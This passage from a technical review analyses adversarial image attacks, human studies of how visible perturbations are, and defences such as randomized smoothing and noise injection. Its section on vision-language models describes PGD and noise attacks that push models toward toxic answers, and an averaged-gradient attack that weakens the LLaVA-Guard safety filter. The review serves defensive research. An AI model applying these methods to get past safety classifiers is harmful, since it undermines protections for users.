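| PGD | 100%, 1.71 | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 |
| PGD, smoothed | 97%, 3.36 | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 2.49 | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 |
| Carlini–Wagner, smoothed | 100%, 1.97 | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 |

Smoothing increased the distortion of PGD but reduced that of the Carlini–Wagner attack by 21% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues call the reduction surprising, since they expected an extra constraint to increase distortion. A constraint can't lower the minimum possible distortion, so the original Carlini–Wagner attack must have produced distortions well above that minimum. Plain PGD had the lowest average distortion on all three networks, which confirms this. The improvement therefore shows that the filter helped that particular search, not that smooth perturbations are smaller in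 general.

Smoothing weakened PGD most on MNIST, where it nearly doubled the distortion. Zhang and colleagues explain that the smoothed step has little in common with the gradient there because digits consist mainly of flat black and white areas. These flat areas are also a problem for the network-moments attacks on MNIST, since a digit has almost no texture to hide noise.

Zhang and colleagues judged visibility by subtracting a blurred version of each adversarial image and magnifying the remaining local variation, which revealed the patterns that ordinary attacks leave behind. Their smoothed Carlini–Wagner perturbation stayed invisible in most of the magnified photographs, even in an example where it had higher distortion than the unsmoothed attack. This is a demanding test, but the researchers judged the pictures themselves.

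*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Bassett, Graves and Reilly, 2020) presents a simpler edge-aware attack. A Sobel filter, which detects edges by measuring how quickly brightness changes across the image, assigns each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The attack limits the change in each pixel to a constant times that weight, so it can make larger changes in busy areas while leaving a clear sky almost untouched.

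They also make the attack account for how people see colour. Equal changes in red, green and blue values don't look equally large, so they measure each change in CIELAB, a colour system in which distance approximates the difference people see. On a blue background, for example, changing one colour channel by 0.2 produced a CIELAB distance of 3, 17 or 77, depending on the channel. The attack takes a step like FGSM's in CIELAB, then converts the image back.

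Bassett and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs. FGSM and the colour-aware attack fooled Inception-v3 on every image. Adding edge weights reduced the success rate to 91% for both targeted and non-targeted attacks. In one example, a photograph of a tank that the network labelled a mobile home, the combined attack's perturbation had a larger L2 norm than FGSM's (4.45 against 3.98) but a smaller L1 norm (1,186 against 1,621). It changed most pixels less and a few pixels more, and Bassett and colleagues found it harder to see.

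These attacks support the claim that people can miss noise that follows an image's structure, but smoothness is only part of the reason. The edge-aware attack has no smoothness term; it avoids flat areas and may add very rough noise elsewhere.

### What viewers noticed

The clearest test of hiding noise in texture is *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), by Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues. They measured local entropy, the variety of grey values around each pixel, and restricted the attack to pixels in high-entropy areas. The attack was otherwise the same as BIM, the iterated version of FGSM.

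The researchers used BIM and the masked attack to make adversarial examples from 80 ImageNet photographs, all with the same target label, and continued each attack until Inception-v3 classified the image as that label with 99% confidence. Then they showed 35 participants 240 pairs of images in random order. In a third of the pairs the images were identical, in a third one image came from BIM, and in the rest one came from the masked attack. Participants saw each pair side by side for five seconds and had to say whether the images were identical.

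Participants called the BIM pairs identical less than half the time, and the masked-attack pairs more than half the time. The difference was very large, with a Cohen's d (a difference in means divided by a standard deviation) of about 2.29. When the two images were identical, participants almost always said so.

In the study by Göpfert and colleagues, masking made the perturbation much harder to notice but not invisible. They conclude that viewers didn't perceive the masked examples as different from the originals, but their statistics don't quite support this, because participants called those pairs identical significantly less often than pairs that really were identical. The researchers also point out some remaining marks near strong edges.

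Both attacks ran until they reached the same certainty, so the comparison also didn't hold the norm fixed. This makes it more relevant to an attacker, who cares about visibility at a given level of success. However, a mask makes the attack harder by leaving fewer pixels to change. In one of the paper's examples, concentrating the attack until its total strength across the image fell from 43% to 4% raised the number of steps from 14 to 86, with larger changes in the pixels that remained available.

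*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) measured how large an ordinary adversarial perturbation can be before viewers notice it. Its 330 participants each looked at 50 images and said whether each one had been perturbed. The images were ten bird photographs in five versions each: the original and copies with perturbation limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels out of 255. Participants did poorly on weak perturbations, but they recognised most of the images with a limit of 4 or more and over 80% of those with a limit of 8.

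Viewers judged one image at a time, which is harder in one way than comparing a pair. But the researchers had first shown them examples of perturbed images, and seeing five versions of each bird may also have helped. Four of every five images were perturbed, and a viewer who always answered "perturbed" would have caught all of them. It is unlikely that many viewers did this, because they did poorly on weak perturbations.

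*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a similar result for larger changes to face photographs. Its perturbations are meant to stop people from training an image generator on someone's photographs, not to fool a classifier. Volunteers compared 30 pairs of images at each noise limit. At a limit of 16 grey levels, they identified the perturbed image 88.3% of the time.

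People can miss weak perturbations even in a direct comparison. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022), 50 people saw two images one after the other and had to say whether they were identical. With the perturbation at a strength of 1 on the study's own scale, they were right 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers designed these perturbations to disturb neural responses in a brain area involved in object recognition, so the result is weak evidence about equally strong attacks on classifiers.

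The limit of 0.031 in most of the NATTACK experiments is about 8 grey levels, the NES attack's limit of 0.05 is about 13, and the targeted network-moments attack can shift every pixel by up to 30. If viewers respond to these perturbations roughly as they did to the ones on birds and faces, they would notice most of them. They might notice even more on MNIST, where the black background has no texture to mask the noise. The random part, with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 levels, would be far harder to see than the mean.

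None of these studies isolates the effect of smoothness. That would require showing people smooth and rough perturbations that fool the same network equally often, at a fixed viewing distance.

### Can a formula replace the viewers?

Tests with viewers take time, so researchers often estimate visibility with a formula, most commonly the L2 norm. The L2 norm is a poor guide because it ignores where in the image the change occurs and whether the changed pixels form a pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite user studies which found that L2 and related norms are largely unsuitable for measuring visibility, and that more sophisticated measures also have limits.

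One such measure is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the average brightness, contrast and detail of two images in small windows and gives 1 for identical images. With the usual constants and an average brightness of 128, adding white noise with a root-mean-square size of 4 grey levels gives an SSIM of about 0.79 on a flat area and 0.98 on texture with a standard deviation of 20 levels. Brightening the whole area by 4 levels, a change of the same root-mean-square size, gives more than 0.999.

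SSIM therefore accounts for masking by texture, unlike the L2 norm. But it barely changes when a perturbation is smooth across a window. A patch that is uniformly 16 levels brighter still scores 0.993 away from its borders, although Sharma and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations perceptible at that limit. Using SSIM to show that a smooth attack is hard to see would therefore be nearly circular.

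LPIPS, another common measure, compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from the two images. It can capture patterns that SSIM misses, but an adversarial perturbation can change a network's features far more than it changes what people see, so LPIPS may overstate the perturbation's visibility. It may also understate visibility if an attacker optimises the perturbation to keep the LPIPS score low.

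Bassett and colleagues used NIMA, a neural network that predicts how people would rate the quality of a photograph, "as a substitute for the large scale human studies". The attack that combined colour and edge awareness changed NIMA's score the least. This is weak evidence about visibility because people can notice a change without thinking that the picture has become worse, and because a perturbation might affect a network like NIMA in ways that people don't see.

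### What does "perceptually feasible" mean?

Alfadly and colleagues describe their sparse and smooth perturbations as "perceptually feasible", by which they mean that the noise contains information "aligned with human perception". By this definition, a perturbation qualifies if it makes sense to a person, which may happen because the person sees it. The term therefore doesn't imply that the perturbation is hard to see.

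In their example of a 3 that LeNet labelled 9, the added brightness at the top left can make the 3 look more like a 9 only if the viewer sees it. The better a perturbation fits the term "perceptually feasible", the more noticeable it is likely to be.

The perturbation may not fool the network in the usual sense. If most people also read the altered digit as a 9, the network has arguably labelled it correctly. If they still read it as a 3 but see an odd mark, the attack has fooled the network but not gone unnoticed. The altered digit fits the common idea of an adversarial example only if people read it as a 3 and see nothing unusual. The pictures in the paper can't establish which case applies, because the researchers interpreted them knowing both the original digit and the network's answer.

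People can recognise a cat in a grainy photograph and still see the grain, so asking them to name an object doesn't show whether they noticed a perturbation. In *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), neither adversarial perturbations nor Gaussian noise affected how people categorised images. The paper suggests that people are unaware of adversarial noise, but these judgements alone don't support that.

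Perturbations can also influence people's judgements directly. In the experiment with 38 people, each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns, and participants chose which of two classes the image belonged to. According to the paper's title, some adversarial examples fooled people under this time pressure. The network-moments group's claim about the 3 and the 9 concerns this kind of influence. To test it, they could have asked one group of viewers to name the digit and another to say whether anyone had altered it.

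## Can a classifier be protected against Gaussian attacks?

A defender can prove that a Gaussian attack with a small mean shift will usually fail, provided the classifier is accurate under white noise of the same variance. Attacks built on network moments may shift the mean much further than this proof covers. Training on noisy images and adding noise inside a network also help in experiments, but those experiments used plain white noise or gradient-based attacks.

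### How far can the mean shift?

The proof comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose a classifier gives an image the right label in a share p of draws of white noise with standard deviation σ. If an attacker shifts the mean of this noise by a vector of length s, the share of draws with the right label is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

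where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and turns a share into a number of standard deviations.

If σ = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 brightness scale and 99% of noisy draws get the right label (p = 0.99), then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33. A shift of 0.25 is one standard deviation, which lowers this value to 1.33. At least about 91% of draws therefore keep the right label, whatever the direction of the shift. The guaranteed share falls to one half at a shift of 2.33 × 0.25, or about 0.58. For any smaller shift, the right label remains the most frequent.

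The theorem holds for any classifier, so its proof is based on the worst one that still classifies a share p of the draws correctly before the shift. That classifier makes its errors where the shift increases the probability of a draw by the largest factor. For two normal distributions with the same covariance σ²I, this factor depends only on the position along the shift. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. Applying the earlier flip formula to this boundary gives the bound.

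The three-pixel classifier reaches this worst case exactly. White noise leaves its label unchanged in 92% of draws, which corresponds to 1.41 standard deviations. The shift (−10, +10, 0) is 2.83 standard deviations long, so the bound guarantees an unchanged label in only 8% of draws, which is the rate the shifted noise produces.

If the defender also knows how often the strongest wrong class appears, the radius can be larger. For a right label in 60% of draws and no wrong label in more than 10%, Cohen and colleagues guarantee a radius of

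(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(0.6) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)],

which is 0.19 for σ = 0.25. Without the second figure, the radius would be only 0.06.

### The bound for a general covariance

For noise with covariance Σ, the length of the shift in standard deviations is √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), so at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ))

of the draws keep the right label. This follows from rescaling the space until the noise becomes white. *ANCER* (2021) uses the same measure of length and gives results for any positive definite covariance, although its method keeps to diagonal ones for efficiency.

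On the three-pixel classifier, the shift (−10, +10, 0) is 2.0 standard deviations long when the noise moves the first two pixels in opposite directions, and 14.1 when it moves them together. The guarantee therefore covers only smaller shifts along directions in which the noise varies little, so the guaranteed region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) converts the region back to a ball by using the smallest standard deviation of any pixel, which can make the guarantee much weaker.

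*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that the radius doesn't depend on the mean of the noise. All that matters is how far the attacker's new mean is from the mean at which the defender measured p. The same bound also applies to attacks, so if 99% of draws from a Gaussian attack produce the same wrong label, moving the attack's mean by less than 2.33σ can't reduce that share below one half. In the targeted attack on MNIST, where σ is at most 1.4 grey levels, this protects the attack only against shifts of up to about 3.3 levels.

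### Smaller variances and repeated draws

The theorem compares two distributions that differ only in their mean. It gives no guarantee if the attacker also changes the variance, even slightly.

A classifier that is accurate under white noise of one strength may fail under slightly weaker noise, because the length of white noise is nearly constant. For a photograph, it is about 388σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ. Reducing σ by 1% shortens the typical draw by 3.9σ, so draws at the two strengths almost never have the same length. A classifier could in principle label nearly every draw at one strength correctly and nearly every draw at the other wrongly. Real networks usually cope better with weaker noise, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

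The bound also does not guarantee that every draw is classified correctly. If 91% of draws keep the right label, an attacker who tries 50 has about a 99% chance of finding one that is misclassified.

The bound is also too weak to rule out the network-moments attack on an ordinary LeNet. Suppose LeNet labelled an image correctly in all of 100,000 draws of noise with σ = 1.4 grey levels. At 99.9% confidence, the bound would guarantee the majority label only for mean shifts of up to 5.4 levels in total length, while the attack allows shifts of up to 840.

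### Randomized smoothing as a defence

In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh white noise to each one, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The noise must be part of the defence so that the attacker can't reduce its variance. Stronger noise can give a larger certified radius, which is the size of change to the image that the defence is certified to withstand.

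The guarantee then covers every perturbation shorter than the radius, whether fixed or random. A Gaussian attack with any mean and covariance can therefore succeed at most as often as its draws exceed that length. This limit holds even when the variances are unknown, but it is very cautious for white noise. With a radius of 0.58, white noise on a photograph is too long for the guarantee once its standard deviation exceeds 0.4 grey levels per value, although noise this weak would hardly ever change a label.

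Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet images and measured what share of 500 test images the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee. The table gives the best noise level for each radius.

| Guaranteed radius | Correct without attack | Correct with guarantee | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
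| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1 covers a change of the full 255 levels to one value or of 8 levels to each of 1,000 values. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes the classifier less accurate on unattacked images.

The defender can only estimate p by sampling, which limits the radius further. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card, with at most a 0.1% chance that the guarantee was wrong. Even if all the copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. To cover the 840-level mean shift allowed in the targeted MNIST attack, σ would have to be at least 0.86 of the brightness range.

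Labelling an image without calculating a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images because the vote was too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause abstentions with a perturbation that splits the vote almost evenly, even inside the guaranteed radius.

Smoothing doesn't improve every classifier. A two-class linear classifier gives the same labels after smoothing, and the distance the theorem guarantees is just the input's original distance from the boundary. Any improvement has to come from boundaries that aren't flat or from how the defender trains the network.

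### Training on noisy images

The simplest training method, Gaussian augmentation, adds white noise to training images while keeping their labels. Smoothing depends on this method because clean and noisy images hardly overlap in a high-dimensional space, so there is no reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to recognise noisy ones.

Augmentation alone is a poor defence against an optimised mean shift, since PGD fooled the PRBench network on nearly every image even after it was trained with uniform noise.

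Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, replaced the noisy copies with a penalty based on network moments. For an image x with label y, their training loss is

ℓ(g(x), y) + α · ℓ(E[g(x + n)], y),

where g gives the logits, n is zero-mean noise, ℓ is the usual classification loss and α sets the weight of the penalty.

Linearizing the network at every training step would be too slow, so they apply the exact average only to the first ReLU layer:

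1. Calculate the mean and variance of each input to that layer.
2. Use the one-ReLU formula to get the layer's average outputs.
3. Pass these averages through the rest of the network as if they were ordinary activations.

The penalty takes little more than one extra forward pass to compute. But like the definition of being fooled in expectation, it depends only on the average logits. For the usual convex losses, the loss of the average logits is never higher than the average loss over noise draws, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee good results on individual noisy images.

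Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem say the gain is equivalent to training with 3 to 21 noisy copies of each image. They tested LeNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), and AlexNet on the two CIFAR datasets. They measured robustness as the share of labels that stayed the same under noise, averaged over 30 noise levels from 0 to 0.5, with one draw per level.

On MNIST, the penalty matched 21-fold augmentation without reducing clean accuracy. With the penalty, LeNet was reportedly twice as robust as the best augmented network on CIFAR-10 and about 5% more robust on CIFAR-100. AlexNet's robustness improved by 15% on CIFAR-10 and about 25% on CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-100 comparison allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to 4.83%.

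The comparison used the best result from each method, but the penalty had more chances to do well. Its listed settings allow 63 combinations of noise level and α for each dataset, against 20 for augmentation. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet did worse with augmentation than with no defence, which the researchers say could be due to its value of α. A better-tuned augmentation baseline might therefore have reduced the gap.

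In *Network Moments*, Alfadly and colleagues make a much stronger claim, citing evidence that moment penalties improve robustness "by two orders of magnitude" against both Gaussian and other popular attacks. The 2019 experiments don't support this figure. They used only zero-mean noise and no gradient-based attacks, and their reported gains are far smaller. If robustness is the share of labels that stay the same, it could rise a hundredfold only if it started at 1% or less.

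### Does the covariance of injected noise matter?

Some defences add noise to a hidden layer instead of the image. Here the defender can choose the covariance of the noise, and researchers disagree about which directions should receive the most.

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, learn a full covariance for the layer before the final classification. For two classes, let w be the weights of the final layer. The noise gives the score a variance of wᵀΣw, the same quantity that an attacker with zero-mean noise would maximise. If an attack can change the score by at most Δ, it can raise the probability of an error by at most

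Δ / √(2π wᵀΣw).

This holds because the density of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ never exceeds 1/(σ√(2π)). Eustratiadis and colleagues therefore train the network to increase wᵀΣw, which aligns the noise with the classifier's weights.

However, the bound limits only the increase in error, not the total. Suppose a correct score is 2 above the boundary and an attack reduces this lead to 1. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the error rate rises from 2% to 16%. With a standard deviation of 4, it rises from 31% to 40%. The stronger noise reduces the attack's effect but raises the error rate with or without the attack. Training has to increase the lead to compensate, so the method also keeps the ordinary classification loss.

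Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, hypothesize instead that noise should vary most in directions irrelevant to the class. They estimate the noise covariance from the differences between a layer's activations on altered and clean images, then freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the rest on clean images while adding the noise.

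Their main experiments used a small LeNet-like network on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives its accuracy with three covariances of equal total variance and with no noise. Square is a black-box attack, and the last row uses ordinary Gaussian noise at severity 4 out of 5.

| Test images | Full covariance | Diagonal | Isotropic | No injected noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.16 | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
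| Square, ε = 0.16 | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |

Correlations in the defender's noise clearly helped here. All three covariances have the same total variance, which makes the comparison unusually direct, but each one came from the same kind of alteration as the test images. The benefit also carried over between attacks. Against AutoPGD, a stronger version of PGD, at ε = 0.18, accuracy was 33% with a covariance estimated from Gaussian noise and 25% with one estimated from AutoPGD itself.

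Ordinary adversarial training still did better, reaching 74% accuracy against PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57% for the full covariance. Gaussian augmentation also generally beat the injected noise against weak and moderate attacks. Preble and colleagues call their method a proof of concept. Injecting the noise reduced accuracy on clean images, which they take as a sign that they haven't found the ideal covariance.

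### Combining noise with a filter

Defences that add random noise can look stronger than they are because the noise makes the attacker's gradients unreliable. An attacker can avoid this by averaging gradients over many draws of the noise, a method called expectation over transformation. Eustratiadis and colleagues used 50 draws per step in their tests and saw little change beyond 40.

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) defend a classifier by adding white noise to the image and then applying a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar brightness and so preserves edges. They argue that the noise disrupts attacks that rely on a thin region of wrong labels, while the filter removes perturbations that lie far from natural images.

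The table gives accuracy for an EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8 grey levels.

| Defence | Clean images | Gradient-based attack | Attack averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The combination gained more than its parts did in total, but averaging over the noise cut its accuracy under attack by almost half. The loss was much smaller after adversarial training. The largest network with this defence reached 74.3% against AutoAttack and 73.0% against the averaged version. Stalder and colleagues still suspect that the filter hides gradients from the attacker, because some of the gain at larger perturbations disappeared under their own attack, which bypassed this effect.

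They also report strong results on plain Gaussian noise, but they did not test noise with an optimised mean. The filter would probably weaken a mean shift that changes sign from pixel to pixel, while a smooth shift, like the one Alfadly and colleagues encourage with total variation, could pass through almost unchanged.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer text prompts about images, so an attack on them may aim for harmful text instead of a wrong label. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary white noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, makes harmful answers more likely. They gave three models 1,200 difficult prompts and counted the toxic responses.

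They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones, and added noise of varying strength to 70% of the training images. The table gives the share of toxic responses. The last two columns show results for the fine-tuned models under a PGD attack limited to 32 grey levels, first without a purification step and then with one.

| Model | Before: clean, noisy | After: clean, noisy | After: PGD | After: PGD, purified |
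|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5%, 57.2% | 29.9%, 34.5% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 57.7%, 60.1% | 43.6%, 42.3% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8%, 44.1% | 16.0%, 16.5% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Fine-tuning lowered the rates on clean images too, so much of the improvement comes from the safety examples. The gap between the rates on clean and noisy images is a better measure of resistance to noise. It shrank from 9.3 to 0.5 percentage points for MiniGPT-4, but only from 6.7 to 4.6 for InternVL2. Noise also made the original models less useful. InternVL2's score on a general benchmark, for example, fell from 59.9% to 54.4%.

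Fine-tuning with noise did not stop PGD attacks, so Wang and colleagues added DiffPure, which puts a little noise into the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. They argue that this turns an adversarial perturbation into Gaussian-like noise, which the fine-tuned model can handle.

Their evidence that the remaining pixel changes are "Gaussian-like" is a roughly Gaussian histogram. But a histogram ignores where the changes occur, so a fixed mean shift aimed at the decision boundary can have the same histogram. The fall in toxic responses is better evidence that DiffPure removed the harmful direction. Their account doesn't mention PGD images optimised against DiffPure, so an attacker who knows about the purification might do better.

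*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for models that take an image and a text prompt. It covers attacks that both shift the image and add words to the prompt. If the text stays the same, the guarantee reduces to the bound of Cohen and colleagues.

They applied it to LLaVA-Guard, which judges whether a text and image are unsafe together. On 100 examples, the average guaranteed image radius was 3.99 when only the image was smoothed and 3.76 when the guarantee also covered one added token (a word or part of one). These radii aren't directly comparable with the smaller ones for ImageNet, because the filter doesn't use a majority vote. It counts an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about one in 22,000) get that label. With σ = 1, an input half of whose noisy copies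 are labelled unsafe gets a radius of 3.91 under this rule, but zero under a majority vote. Such a low threshold also risks flagging harmless inputs.

Delattre and colleagues attacked the smoothed filter using gradients averaged over the defender's noise. This is close to optimising the mean of a Gaussian attack, except that the defender supplies the randomness. With text and image changes at the guaranteed limits, they report a "safe" rate of 74%, far below the 99.995% needed to break the guarantee. If this is the average share of noisy copies labelled safe, the attack would have beaten an ordinary majority vote. Tripling the image limit raised the rate only to 77%, while allowing four more tokens raised it to 90%, so the added text was more effective.

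### Which attacks did the defences face?

The table separates tests with plain white noise from tests with gradient-based attacks and with Gaussian noise that the attacker optimised.

| Defence | White noise | Gradient-based attacks | Optimised Gaussian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | yes, to calculate the radius | yes | no |
| Moment penalty, Alfadly and colleagues | yes | no | no |
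| Aligned covariance, Eustratiadis and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Estimated covariance, Preble and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Noise and filter, Stalder and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning and DiffPure, Wang and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Text and image smoothing, Delattre and colleagues | yes, to calculate the radius | yes, averaged over the defender's noise | no |

The gradient-based tests are more relevant to an attack that relies on its mean shift, because optimising the mean follows nearly the same gradient. A defence that fails against PGD will probably also fail against such an attack at a similar perturbation size. The white-noise tests are closer to a zero-mean attack, but they don't cover an attacker who aligns the covariance with the network's gradient. A defender could test this case with little computation by finding the gradient at each image and adding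 zero-mean noise only along that line.
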